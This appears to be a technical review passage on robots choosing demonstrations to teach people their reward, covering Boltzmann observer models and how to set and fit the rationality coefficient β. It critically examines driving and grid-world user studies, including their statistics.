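This is the normalised selection rule with only one alternative, the learner's current guess. In the mud example at β = 1, when the learner believes w = 1, the ratio is 3.4 for A and 8.4 for B, so the teacher shows B. Once the learner's guess reaches 2, the ratios are 1.6 for A and 1.1 for B, so the teacher shows A. The order is the same as in the greedy lesson for a tolerant observer, but here the teacher changes scene because it can see that the learner has improved.

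Yengera and colleagues show that, for a small enough learning rate, the learner's expected progress towards θ* from a demonstration rises with the demonstration's difficulty score for the learner and falls with its difficulty score for the teacher. The derivation treats the normalising constant as the same for every demonstration, but demonstrations from different starting points have different constants because the available trajectories differ. Yengera and colleagues also prove that the learner gets within any distance ε of θ* after a number of demonstrations that grows only with log(1/ε). This proof requires the learning rate to be smaller than a multiple of ε²c², where c is the smallest fraction of the remaining distance closed at any step, yet c can't exceed a constant times the learning rate. These requirements conflict for small ε, so the theorem is better evidence for favouring demonstrations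 that are hard for the learner and easy for the teacher than for how fast the learner converges.

The experiments are more persuasive. In a simulated driving course with eight kinds of road, the ratio rule consistently taught maximum-entropy learners faster than random demonstrations, SCOT's lesson, or either difficulty score alone. It also beat a teacher that knew exactly how the learner updated its guess. When the learner got worse at a kind of road it had already mastered, the teacher returned to that kind of road. These results were averages over ten runs with machine learners whose whole policy the teacher could inspect. Checking the policy only every 40 steps worked about as well, but with a human passenger, the teacher would have to find out what the passenger expected the car to do in each situation.

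The method has no separate β. The learner follows a Boltzmann policy with the coefficient fixed at 1, so the length of θ determines how strongly it prefers higher-reward routes. In the driving course, the reward includes −0.5 for grass and −10 for a pedestrian. At β = 1, crossing one patch of grass makes a route 61% as likely as an otherwise equal one, while hitting a pedestrian makes it 0.005% as likely. The learner's estimate of θ can grow longer as it sees more consistent demonstrations, making the learner more exact over time. A fixed β alone can't represent this change. The theory also assumes that the teacher is a Boltzmann agent with the true weights. For a robot that always takes its unique best trajectory, the teacher's score is always 1, and the rule reduces to showing whatever the learner finds least likely, which was one of the weaker variants in the driving course.

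### Many environments and an infinite β

Larian and colleagues (July 2026) go to the other extreme. Their likelihoods all include a rationality coefficient β, but their theory and algorithm let β go to infinity, which they describe as the case of an expert teacher. In that limit, only inequalities on the weights remain. Their algorithm, HSCOT, first collects every distinct inequality that any feedback in any training environment could supply. It then greedily chooses environments, and feedback within them, until the chosen feedback supplies all of these inequalities.

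The experiments compared HSCOT with a teacher who spread the same amount of feedback at random, using 50 grid layouts and 50 layouts with lava, with ten of each held out. A machine learner taught by HSCOT made no errors on the held-out grids and almost none on the held-out lava layouts, while one taught by the random teacher lost more reward on both. HSCOT used fewer environments, 4.3 against 5.2 for demonstrations on the grids and 5.5 against 7.1 with lava. Since these counts are close, most of the benefit probably came from which environments and feedback HSCOT chose.

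When β is infinite, the size of a margin doesn't affect which examples are chosen. The collection removes duplicate inequalities but, as defined, keeps ones that follow from others. In the mud example, it would include both "at least 2.5 steps" from A and "at least 1.5" from B, so a robot would have to show both, even though an exact learner could infer the second from the first. Seeing B too might help a tolerant observer, but the algorithm doesn't include it for that reason.

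In the lava layouts, an infinite β can hide how little one demonstration teaches about the penalty for each step. The true weights are −8 for lava and −0.05 for each step. A rival with the same weights, except 0 for each step, has a margin in any scene of at most 0.05 for each step by which the two routes differ. HSCOT counts that distinction as taught after one demonstration, but at β = 1 and a difference of five steps, the rival would keep at least 78% of its weight. One demonstration could be enough for distinctions involving lava.

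One result from the random teacher suggests that large reward differences matter even to an exact learner when feedback is scarce. In the lava layouts, emergency stops taught the learner more than comparisons of randomly chosen trajectories, although a stop normally gives less information about the reward. The stops tended to happen just before the robot entered lava, whereas few random pairs differed in whether they touched it. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. To choose examples in that setting, the algorithm would need to consider how much the rewards of two options differ, as well as which is higher.

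## Setting and fitting the temperature

A robot can't choose between mud scenes A and B until someone gives it a value for β, because B suits an observer with β below about 0.655 and A suits one with β above it. A designer can pick a β that produces sensible lessons, fit β to people's answers, or give the robot a range of values instead of one. Researchers have tested some of these options more than others. Most of the evidence on fitting comes from robots that learn from people, where β describes the person acting rather than the person watching.

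### Working backwards from the lesson

Huang and colleagues had no measurements of β when they built their driving lessons. They set both β and the tolerance τ by reasoning that people are teachable but inexact, and so should benefit from several examples instead of one or two. For each observer model, they tried every power of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and kept the values at which the imagined observer's belief in θ* rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. Among those, they chose the value at which the greedy search selected the most distinct examples.

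The 0.1 requirement rules out very small values of β, for which the observer's belief barely changes, and very large ones, for which the observer learns almost everything from the first example and gains little from later ones.

In the mud example, with only scenes A and B available and ten showings allowed, β = 0.01 fails because the belief rises by only 0.04, and β = 10 fails because the belief is already 0.993 after one showing. Both 0.1 and 1 pass, but the rule selects 0.1 because the search then uses both scenes, whereas at β = 1 it shows A every time. After watching the robot take a six-step detour, an observer with β = 0.1 still gives "mud is free" 55% as much weight as the true reward, which seems too high for a grid where people can count the steps.

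The rule also depends heavily on which scenes are available. If the robot can also show scene C, which has larger margins than A and B under every rival, the search selects only C at any β. The values 0.01, 0.1 and 1 all pass with one distinct example each, so the rule can't distinguish between observers whose precision differs a hundredfold.

The procedure uses no human data, so its result is a guess about people. Huang and colleagues later collected ratings that could have tested this guess. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well each of four trajectories matched the car's driving style. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of all five models, using the β values the rule had chosen, and found only weak correlations, between 0.34 and 0.40. Because they did not refit β to the ratings, we can't tell whether the correlations were weak because of a poor choice of β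 or a poor model.

### Fitting β to people's predictions

To fit β, a researcher shows people a lesson, asks what the robot will do in a new scene, and looks for the β that makes their answers most probable. If person i gives answer aᵢ, the log-likelihood is

L(β) = Σ log P_β(aᵢ | lesson), where P_β(a | lesson) = Σ P_β(θ | lesson) over the candidates θ whose best trajectory is a

The first sum runs over people. Since β is a single number, one can compute L on a fine grid of β values and choose the one that gives the highest L.

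Suppose 100 people watch example A once and then predict the robot's route in a scene with one patch of mud and a 2.25-step detour. Of the candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3, only w = 3 leads to the detour, so the model expects the share of people who predict it to equal the belief in w = 3:

p(β) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5β) + e^(−1.5β) + e^(−2.5β))

If 70 of 100 people predict the detour, the log-likelihood is L(β) = 70 log p(β) + 30 log(1 − p(β)), which peaks where p(β) = 0.7, at β ≈ 2. Sampling error alone means β could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.8. If everyone predicted the detour, the best-fitting β would be infinite, and if fewer than 25 people did, it would be zero. A test scene in which all the candidates predict the same route would provide no information about β.

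Asking people directly which mud penalty they think the robot has gives more information per person, because it shows how they divide their belief among 0, 1 and 2. Using ratings from 1 to 7, as in the driving study, also requires assuming a rule for converting probabilities into ratings.

The fit also depends on how people turn belief into an answer. The formula assumes that someone who is 70% sure of the detour predicts it 70% of the time. If people instead always give the answer they think is more likely, those with a β above about 0.9 predict the detour after seeing A, and the rest predict the mud. The same 70 answers then mean that 70% of people have a β above that value. Asking each person the same kind of question several times can show whether people share one temperature and answer noisily or have different temperatures and answer consistently.

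### Calibrating with a reward people already know

Answers given after a lesson mix up two things, how precisely people compare rewards and what they have concluded about this robot. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, separate them with a calibration phase. They studied robots that learn rewards from people, so the roles are reversed. They tell the person a reward r, ask for choices that serve it, and find

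β̂ = the β that maximises β × r(chosen option) − log Σ exp(β × r(option)), with the sum over all the options

The log-likelihood is concave in β, so any local maximum is also the global one. Setting its derivative to zero shows that β̂ is the value at which a Boltzmann chooser's average reward equals the reward the person earned. If the person always picks the best option, β̂ goes to infinity, and if they do no better than chance, β̂ is zero.

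The same method would suit observers. A researcher could tell people that a robot's mud penalty is 2 steps and ask whether it would cross one patch or take a 2.5-step detour. Crossing is better by half a step, so a Boltzmann judge answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5β)), and if 73% of people are right, β ≈ 2. An observer of example A has to make the same comparison when considering w = 2, but this question measures precision without involving a lesson.

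Calibration requires people to keep a made-up reward in mind, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult in some settings. A mud penalty is easy to state, but few people could use the five weights of the driving task. The alternative is to treat the reward as unknown and average over candidate rewards while fitting β, as the prediction method above does.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) also fits the rule by which people learn, by maximising the likelihood of their actions, though its learners are learning how a robot moves rather than its reward. In tests with simulated learners on a robot arm and a lunar lander, the error in the recovered beliefs fell as the likelihood rose. One kind of simulated learner ignored corrections below a threshold, much like an observer with a tolerance τ. In the arm task, the robot never reached the point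 where it could stop teaching that learner.

### A number that depends on its units

Designers can't simply reuse a β fitted in one task for another, because the data determine only the product of β and the reward scale. If the mud researcher measured routes in half steps, every regret would double and the fitted β would fall from 2 to 1, even though nobody's judgement had changed. Searching for β between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ makes sense only when the designer doesn't know the scale in advance.

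Values of β from different tasks can't be compared without accounting for the scale of the rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers rewards from expert behavior, uses simulated experts with β = 3 on a lunar landing task and β = 5 on a highway task. The method's prior gives rewards a typical size of 50 for landing and 1 for the highway, so β multiplied by reward size is 150 for the landing expert and 5 for the highway expert. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) similarly gives its simulated demonstrators coefficients of 80 for a robot arm and 50 for a grid, and these numbers alone don't show which demonstrator is more precise.

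Leaving β out is still a choice of β, because it fixes the value at 1 in whatever units the features have. Ghosal and colleagues note that this default is common.

Normalising the features helps by making the scale explicit. For the driving features that Huang and colleagues rescaled, a weight of −1 means that the largest possible increase in the feature lowers the reward by one unit.

A designer could also divide the regret by some typical amount, but the gap between the best and worst trajectory in the same scene is a poor divisor in the mud example. There are only two routes, so the regret under any rival that prefers the mud equals the whole gap, and dividing gives 1 whether w is 0, 1 or 2. This removes the differences in regret that distinguish the Boltzmann observer from one who judges by strategy.

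Using one divisor for the whole task avoids this. Under the true penalty of 3, the two routes differ by 0.5 steps in A and 6 in B, an average of 3.25, so a β of 2 per step becomes 6.5 per typical gap. That number has no units, so a researcher could compare it with a value from a driving study. The two values would agree only if the reward differences people overlook grow in proportion to the stakes, which the researcher could check by running the calibration questions in both tasks.

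Changing the reward can shift β even when the units stay fixed. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to simulated people with systematic biases and compared the fitted values across rewards. β hardly varied for short-sighted people, who discount later rewards too heavily. It varied a lot for people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, so a β calibrated on one reward was a poor estimate for another. People who watch a robot may have both biases.

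### A range of temperatures

Even a well-measured average β may describe few individuals. A designer can give the robot a prior over β, a probability for each value the next observer might have, and have it choose the lesson that maximizes the observer's expected belief in θ*.

Suppose some observers in the mud example have β = 0.1 and the rest have β = 1. Those with β = 0.1 learn a little more from B, ending with a belief of 0.297 instead of 0.278. Those with β = 1 learn more from A, ending with 0.523 instead of 0.468. To maximise average belief, the robot should show A unless more than about three quarters of the observers have β = 0.1, because the choice of example affects the other group's belief about three times as much. This objective therefore favours the people who are easiest to teach, and a designer who wants everyone to reach some minimum belief would need a different one.

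The observer may also be uncertain about β, if they think the robot sometimes errs and don't know how often. They then weigh each pair of reward and reliability together:

P(θ, β | lesson) ∝ P(θ) × P(β) × P(lesson | θ, β)

If the observer uses the regret form and an exponential prior on β with mean b, averaging over β gives a rival reward with total margin M a weight of 1 / (1 + bM), instead of the exp(−bM) it would have with β fixed at b. For b = 1 and a total margin of 10, the rival keeps 9% of its weight instead of 0.005%. The observer therefore takes much longer to rule out rivals, because it can explain the robot's choices under a rival reward by assuming that the robot is careless.

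The regret form is unsuitable for learning β. Its likelihood never exceeds 1 and equals 1 for every reward when β = 0, so each example that counts against any rival also lowers the observer's estimate of β. After ten flawless trips, the observer would think the robot less reliable than before. The normalised form avoids this problem. Under w = 3, it gives the detour in A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5β)), which rises with β, so consistent good choices count as evidence of reliability. Huang and colleagues could ignore the normalising constant when choosing examples, but anyone inferring β from behaviour needs it. The constant is less important when fitting β to observers' answers, because that likelihood sums to one over the possible answers in either form.

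Joint inference has worked when the person teaches and the robot learns. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), the robot learned each person's reward more accurately by keeping a distribution over their way of teaching as well as one over their reward. When the simulated teachers made random errors that the robot's model left out, the robot became worse at identifying their strategies but still performed about as well as a learner that knew the strategy.

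Estimating β for each person takes many questions. If a calibration question has two options with nearly equal rewards, the person answers almost at random at any plausible β. If the reward gap is huge, they almost always answer correctly. Either kind of question gives little information about β. The most informative gap is about 2.4 times the temperature, where the person answers correctly 92% of the time. Even if every question has that gap, the standard error is about half of β after nine questions and a quarter of it after 36. A passenger might tolerate nine questions, which would give their β only to within a factor of about two.

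The robot might do better by testing what the person has learned instead of estimating how precisely they judge. The system in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* tests the learner between examples, updates its model of their beliefs after each answer, and uses that model to pick the next example. A person who judges imprecisely gets more examples, so the robot doesn't need to know their β. In a user study, the system reduced the regret of people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline.

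### More than one β per person

Using a single temperature also means assuming that a person judges everything equally well, which is doubtful even within one lesson. Huang suggests that participants in the driving study may have overlooked the car's acceleration because they watched videos, whereas someone in a realistic simulator with force feedback would have felt it. If so, their precision would be lower for acceleration than for the distance between cars.

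*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) studies robots that ask people which of two trajectories they prefer, and it gives each feature its own β on each question. The robot sets these coefficients before asking, based on which features it expects the person to attend to. A coefficient of zero removes that feature from the likelihood. For an observer with separate coefficients for steps and mud, the effective penalties would be β_steps × steps and β_mud × w × patches.

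Giving each feature its own β creates an ambiguity. An observer with β_steps = 2, β_mud = 1 and a belief that w = 3 gives the same answers as one who has β = 2 for both features and believes that w = 1.5. The robot can't tell from these answers whether the person misunderstands the penalty or pays less attention to the mud. The preference-learning method resolves this by assuming how much attention the person pays to each feature, but a robot that teaches would need separate evidence, such as people's reports of what they saw.

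Precision may also vary with the level of description. Zandonati and colleagues use one inverse temperature for the choice of plan and another for how the person carries it out. Similarly, someone watching a car could be sure that it will merge behind another car but unsure how wide a gap it will leave. Using a separate β for each judgement would let the robot rely on manoeuvres and give less weight to small differences in distance, but it adds a parameter to fit.

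β can also vary from example to example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's choices between outputs, and standard methods use a fixed β for all the choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less. A teaching robot could similarly use a lower β for cluttered scenes, on the assumption that people read them less accurately, and would then estimate less benefit from showing them.

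### Softer and sharper learners than the robot expects

To see what happens when the robot gets β wrong, Huang took lessons designed for one value of β, or of τ in the threshold models, and showed them to simulated learners with half or double that value. The softer learners ended with almost no belief in θ*, whichever lesson they saw. The sharper ones did well with every lesson designed for an inexact learner who judges by regret or Euclidean distance, but learned nothing useful from a random lesson or from the single example designed for the exact learner.

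Halving β can cause such a collapse because the candidate list is long. Suppose the lesson favors θ* over each of 999 rivals by a total margin of nine times the temperature. Each rival keeps a weight of e^(−9) relative to θ*, and the belief in θ* is 0.89. If β is half as large, each rival's weight rises to e^(−4.5), or about 0.011. The 999 weights then add up to 11, and the belief falls to 0.08. If β is twice as large, the belief exceeds 0.9999. With only three rivals, a lesson that reaches 0.89 would still reach 0.62 after halving β.

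The simulation therefore exaggerates the harm to a real passenger. Many of the thousand candidates are close to θ* and lead to nearly the same driving, so a person who can't single out θ* may still predict the car well. The simulation also doesn't show how much of the loss came from the wrong lesson, because Huang kept the original lessons and did not compute the ones the robot would have chosen had it known that the learner was soft. In the exponential models, showing every example twice exactly cancels a halved β if the learner's mistakes are independent. No lesson had more than eight examples, so 16 would have been enough, and the practical danger is ending a lesson too early.

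Whether underestimating or overestimating β does more harm depends on the length of the lesson. If the robot can show only one mud scene, underestimating does more harm. A robot that assumes β is 0.1 shows B, and an observer whose β is really 10 ends at 0.5, when A would have brought them to 0.993. Overestimating β only leaves a low-β observer at 0.278 instead of 0.297.

The ranking reverses when the robot can show up to ten examples. A robot that assumes β = 10 and stops once the belief it predicts passes 0.99 shows A once, which leaves the soft observer's belief at 0.278. A robot that assumes β = 0.1 shows B four times and A six times, which brings the soft observer to 0.514 and an observer with β = 10 to near certainty. The observer with β = 10 sees nine more examples than necessary.

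### Misjudged rationality when robots learn from people

Ghosal and colleagues also found that underestimating β is the safer mistake, but for a different reason. In their experiments, a person acts and a robot infers the reward. A robot that overestimates β treats the person's mistakes as deliberate, so it becomes confident in the wrong reward. In the teaching problem, the observer infers the reward using their own β, and the robot's error in estimating β affects only which examples they see.

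Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations in grid worlds with coloured squares and 1,000 possible rewards. When the simulated people acted very noisily, a robot that assumed β = 1 inferred the reward much less well than one that fitted β, which did about as well as one that knew the true value. They measured how much reward the robot would lose by acting on its conclusions, which penalises near misses less than measuring its belief in exactly θ* would. Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or attended mainly to the most intense moments, but not when they were overoptimistic. The robot that fitted β often still did much worse than one that knew the bias.

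Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions, two of which are too strong. One is that if the person is optimal, the true reward has the highest likelihood at any assumed β. The proof drops the normalising constant. Example A is a counterexample, because at β = 1 the optimal detour has a likelihood of 0.62 under the true w = 3 and 0.92 under w = 5. Another is that the robot's confidence grows with the assumed β, but the proof compares only β = 0 with infinite β. With w = 3 and w = 5 as the only candidates, the belief after A is evenly split at β = 0, leans 60 to 40 towards w = 5 at β = 1, and returns to an even split as β grows. The third proposition, which is sound, is that if the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. That is enough to explain why overestimating β is dangerous when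 people err.

They also ran a study with seven users, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. For each reward, they fitted β on the other four. The fitted β worked better than β = 1 for demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The sample was small, and the awkward controls made it likely that fitting would help.

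The assumed learner can also be wrong in ways that β doesn't capture. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studies people teaching a robot, where a teacher's picture of the learner goes out of date when somebody else has taught it in the meantime. In simulation, learning from a teacher with perfect knowledge of the learner took about half as many rounds as letting the learner choose its own questions, but the advantage shrank when four teachers took turns. To address this, the learner stated something it already believed, chosen to correct the teacher's picture. In a study with 101 people, these statements brought the learner closer to the true reward than making no statements or giving a plain summary of its beliefs. A robot that teaches people could likewise ask them what they now expect it to do, and their answers would reveal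 the effects of a wrong β.

### When the person gets better at judging

Every method so far treats β as constant during a lesson. A person who watches a car for an hour might also learn to notice smaller differences in how it drives, which would raise their β.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which a machine infers the reward of a person who is still discovering what they like. The paper keeps β fixed and lets the person's estimate of the reward, R̂ₜ, approach the true reward over time, so the person takes action a at time t with probability proportional to exp(β × R̂ₜ(a)). It notes that a β growing without limit could instead represent a person who explores at first and settles down later. For a person with fixed β, it proves that the machine can recover the reward, with an error that becomes small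 on average, by finding the reward whose Boltzmann probabilities match how often the person has taken each action. This strategy needs the correct β because of the scale problem. If the true value is 2 and the machine assumes 1, it will infer reward differences twice as large as the real ones.

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) estimates a person's rationality while they and a robot control a system together. It measures how many levels deep the person reasons about the robot instead of how precisely they compare rewards. At the first level, the person acts as if the robot contributed nothing, and at each higher level they expect the robot to reason one level below them. This level would be hard to convert into a β, since someone can anticipate a partner well and still choose wrongly between options with similar rewards.

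To track β during a lesson, a robot would have to separate sharper judgement from better knowledge of the reward, because both make a person's predictions more accurate. It could do this by asking calibration questions before and after the lesson about which route suits a stated mud penalty. Since the penalty is stated, the person's beliefs about the robot's own penalty don't matter, and any improvement must come from sharper judgement. The robot could also use the answers to decide whether to move from obvious examples to close ones sooner than a fixed β implies.

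## What people learned from the chosen examples

The most direct comparison of observer models on real people is the driving study by Huang and colleagues. For every model, the study chose examples from the same 21,216 highway scenes, used the same 1,000 candidate settings of the five reward weights, and aimed to teach the same true reward. Only the assumed observer differed. Even so, the most effective lesson is limited evidence of how people learn, partly because a lesson designed for one kind of learner can also teach another.

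### A cross-test on simulated learners

Before recruiting participants, Huang and colleagues ran their cross-test on simulated learners. Even a random lesson was enough for the exact learner. Every learner did best with its own lesson, since the robot had picked it to raise that learner's belief. The two lessons chosen with Euclidean distance also worked well for most of the other learners.

In the cross-test, the Euclidean lesson suited several kinds of learner, so people may learn most from it even if they judge by something other than Euclidean distance. A lesson that teaches people poorly is more informative. If people judged by regret, with the β that the robot assumed, the lesson designed for such a learner should have taught them about as well as any other.

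### The driving study

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into six groups, one for exact elimination and one for each inexact model. Each person saw a single lesson, because a second lesson about the same car would have interfered with the first. The scenes appeared one at a time, in the order the algorithm chose them. At the end, participants had to name the car's two possible goals (merging right and driving forward). Huang and colleagues excluded the 30 people who got this wrong from the analysis. The remaining 161 had an average age of 37.

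People can't write down a weight vector, and they can't easily drive the way they think someone else would. The researchers therefore tested what participants had learned with six new scenes, one for each of the two manoeuvres in merging, braking and tailgating. Each scene had four possible trajectories, two per manoeuvre. Participants picked the trajectory that best matched the car's driving style and rated how well each of the four matched it, from 1 to 7. The confidence score for a scene is the rating of the chosen trajectory if the choice was right, and the negative of that rating if it was wrong.

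A participant who was always correct and fully confident would score 7. One who guessed among the four options and always gave a confidence rating of 5 would average −2.5, and one who gave the same rating but was right 60% of the time would average 1. Huang plots the group averages on an axis that runs from −2.5 to 1.5, so no group came close to mastering the car's driving. This is probably the study's best evidence against exact elimination, because an exact learner would have known θ* after any of the lessons and picked the right trajectory every time.

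Longer lessons didn't help. The correlation between the number of examples a group saw and how well it did was 0.03.

The choice of distance had a marginal effect, with Euclidean distance best and regret worst (F(2,163) = 2.69, p = .07). The 163 error degrees of freedom are odd, because with six cells they require 169 participants, and the study kept 161, some of whom were in the exact-elimination group. The analysis may have entered the strategy group twice, since its model counts as both a threshold and an exponential model. Counting people twice would make the evidence look a little stronger than it was.

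The experiment found no clear difference between soft and hard updating. The exponential models did slightly worse on average than the threshold models, with the largest gap for Euclidean distance. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to keep track of what is still possible than to maintain a probability distribution. The null result is weak evidence for or against a difference, because the groups had about 27 people each and only two of the three distances give different lessons for the two kinds of updating. The experiment also compared lessons rather than learners, and the cross-test had already shown that both Euclidean lessons work for several kinds of learner.

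The Euclidean model with a threshold, which the researchers call approx*, had the best score of the five models. It beat exact elimination with p = .025, but the researchers chose it for this comparison after seeing the scores. Multiplying the p-value by five, the simplest correction for that choice, gives .125. Most of the other inexact models did not do much better than exact elimination, even though they showed more examples.

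### A comparison with random scenes

To test whether the chosen examples taught people more than watching the robot drive in random scenes, Huang and colleagues recruited another 33 people, kept 28 of them, and showed them eight random scenes, the same number as in the longest designed lesson. Only a third of the scenes involve any interaction with the other car, so a random lesson of eight contains between two and three informative scenes on average.

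The approx* lesson did better than the random one, but not significantly (p = .23). The exact-elimination lesson, which consists of a single scene, seemed to do worse than random.

To avoid using an unusually good or bad random lesson, the researchers generated 1,000, ranked them by the belief in θ* that an exact learner would reach, and used the median lesson. But in the cross-test, a random lesson had been enough to make the exact learner certain. If that is typical, many of the 1,000 lessons were tied, and the median one could still have been unusually good or bad for a person. A single random lesson is also weak evidence of how well people learn from random scenes in general.

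### Manoeuvres that people had not seen

Results on individual test scenes helped Huang and colleagues explain the differences between groups. People did well on a manoeuvre if their lesson had included an example of it. If the lesson had shown only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than people who had seen neither. People who had seen the car merge behind other vehicles but never ahead of them tended to conclude that it always merges behind.

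The researchers counted the helpful examples in each lesson. For a given manoeuvre, the count is the number of examples of it or, if there are none, minus the number of examples of the opposite manoeuvre. A lesson with two merges behind and none ahead therefore counts as 2 for merging behind and −2 for merging ahead. The correlation between this count and the average confidence score was 0.83 (p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹).

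That is a very high correlation, but it is between group averages. Seven groups with six test scenes each give 42 averages, which fits the reported p-value. Averaging hides differences between individuals, and the six averages from each group aren't independent. The researchers also devised the count after seeing the pattern it describes.

Most of the test design also favours coverage. Each of the six manoeuvres had exactly one test scene, so leaving a manoeuvre out of a lesson was sure to lower scores on one sixth of the test. On a real road, leaving out a rarely used manoeuvre would matter less often.

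The harm from one-sided examples is hard to explain if people only infer rewards. In the regret form of the Boltzmann model, an example never lowers belief in the true reward. It can still worsen predictions for a particular scene by reducing belief in a wrong reward that happened to predict the right manoeuvre there, but nothing in the model makes this the usual result of seeing the opposite manoeuvre. A simpler explanation is that people treat a lesson as a representative sample. After seeing a car merge behind three times, they could reasonably suppose that it usually does so. But the robot's lesson isn't representative, because the robot picks scenes for what they reveal about its reward.

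### Adding coverage to the lesson

In response, Huang and colleagues changed what the robot maximises:

P(θ* | lesson) + ν × (number of manoeuvre types shown)

The examples are sorted into eight types of manoeuvre, including two for scenes without any interaction. The weight ν is 0 while another example can still noticeably raise the imagined observer's belief, and 1 after that. Once ν is 1, a new manoeuvre adds 1 to the score, which is more than any gain in belief could add. The robot therefore fills in the missing manoeuvres and uses the observer model only to choose the scene that represents each one.

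The researchers recruited 63 more people, kept 53, and gave each person one of two new lessons. One was the approx* lesson with coverage added, and the other had one random scene of each of the eight types. With the earlier approx* and random groups, this made four groups that differed in whether the lesson had coverage and whether an observer model chose the scenes.

The lesson that combined the observer model with coverage did best, and significantly better than the plain random lesson (p = .049). Coverage with random scenes did not do significantly better than the plain random lesson (p = .159). Huang and colleagues conclude that the observer model is useful as well as coverage. The two p-values don't establish this, because one lesson can beat the random lesson significantly and the other not, without a significant difference between the two. The researchers report no direct test between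 them, and they note that the .049 does not account for multiple hypotheses.

The evidence for coverage itself is marginal. The reported effect is F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07, but an F of 1.82 with those degrees of freedom gives a p of about .18. Huang's thesis repeats both numbers. A t-value of 1.82 with 107 degrees of freedom does give p = .07, so most likely someone reported t as F, and F would then be about 3.3. If the p-value is wrong instead, the experiment gives little support for coverage beyond the correlation that suggested it.

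### Which model predicts people's ratings

A lesson can work even if the model used to choose its examples is wrong. Huang also tested whether each model predicted what people said after the lesson, by correlating its predictions with the average rating that each group gave each trajectory.

| Model of how people predict | Correlation with average ratings |
|---|---|
| The five reward-inference models | 0.34 to 0.40 |
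| Recalling similar scenes (exemplar model) | 0.40 |
| The two combined (hybrid model) | 0.40 to 0.61 |

If the relation is linear, squaring the correlations shows that the reward-inference models account for 12% to 16% of the variation in ratings and the hybrids for up to 37%. Even the best hybrid therefore leaves most of the variation unexplained. Huang gives a range rather than a figure for each model, so the Boltzmann model can't be ranked against its four rivals, but the range is narrow enough that any advantage was small.

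The comparison does favour adding some kind of memory for manoeuvres. The hybrid gives a low probability to any trajectory whose manoeuvre the lesson never showed, which is the pattern the researchers had already found in the same data. Ratings from new participants, or for a different car, would therefore test it more fairly. The exemplar model may also be better than its 0.40 suggests, because a version of its formula that rewards similarity within a manoeuvre might predict the ratings more closely. In the abstract of the 2019 journal version, Huang and colleagues say their candidate models "do not fully capture" how people extrapolate from examples.

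### What the driving study says about Boltzmann observers

Regret was the worst of the three distances and softness made no difference, results that seem to count against the Boltzmann view. But the researchers guessed β instead of fitting it to people, so the regret lesson may have done badly because they guessed wrong. They also guessed the parameters for the Euclidean lessons, which ran the same risk, but those lessons worked for the widest range of simulated learners.

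The Euclidean lesson may have succeeded for another reason. When Huang gave lessons to simulated learners who ignore acceleration, the one from approx* worked best, similar to the result with people. Participants may therefore have compared rewards, as the Boltzmann model assumes, but missed one of the five features. The study can't distinguish this from the explanation that people compare how trajectories look.

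The test scenes also left out the cases where predictions based on regret are most distinctive. The researchers made sure that the three wrong trajectories earned clearly less reward than the right one under θ*, so that the options wouldn't look too similar. That is sensible for testing whether people have the right general idea, but a Boltzmann observer differs from an exact one mainly in tolerating trajectories slightly worse than the best one, and the test offered none.

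Finally, all the groups learned about the same car, whose weights make it fairly assertive and which uses both manoeuvres in each kind of scene. A very timid car might never merge ahead of anyone. Its lesson then could not cover both manoeuvres, and people who expected it always to merge behind would be right. The ranking of the lessons could easily be different for such a car.

### People who choose examples for an observer

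People also choose examples for one another, and how they do it shows what kind of observer they have in mind. *Showing versus Doing* models this in two stages. An imagined observer sees a trajectory ξ and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward, on the assumption that the person acting is a Boltzmann agent who is simply doing the task. The teacher then prefers trajectories that would lead this observer to the true reward:

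P(teacher shows ξ | θ) ∝ P(observer believes θ | ξ)^α

The teacher picks at random when α = 0 and always picks the most revealing trajectory when α is very large. Unlike the robot in the driving study, these teachers can change their behaviour to make it more revealing.

In the experiment with three possible goals, people who were showing a partner the location of the reward favoured the more revealing routes, as the model predicts (p < .001). When the goal was the lower-right corner, the model predicts no difference between the two groups, but those who were showing took a swerving path, with more than one change of direction, on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for the other group (p = .03). They may have swerved to signal that they were now heading straight for the goal.

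The other experiment is closer to teaching a reward with several weights. Sixty people took part, and 58 were kept in the analysis. They moved through a grid of orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or take away 2 points, which gives eight possible rewards. After practising on all eight, some people did the task for points, while others did it knowing that another person would watch them and then have to apply the lesson to a different grid.

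Those who were showing behaved differently in three ways that the model predicts, each with p < .01. They visited a wider variety of coloured tiles. They stayed on safe coloured tiles more often, even when white tiles, which are always safe, were available (87% of their steps after reaching the first coloured tile, against 82%). They also revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average against 0.10. None of this changed how many points they earned.

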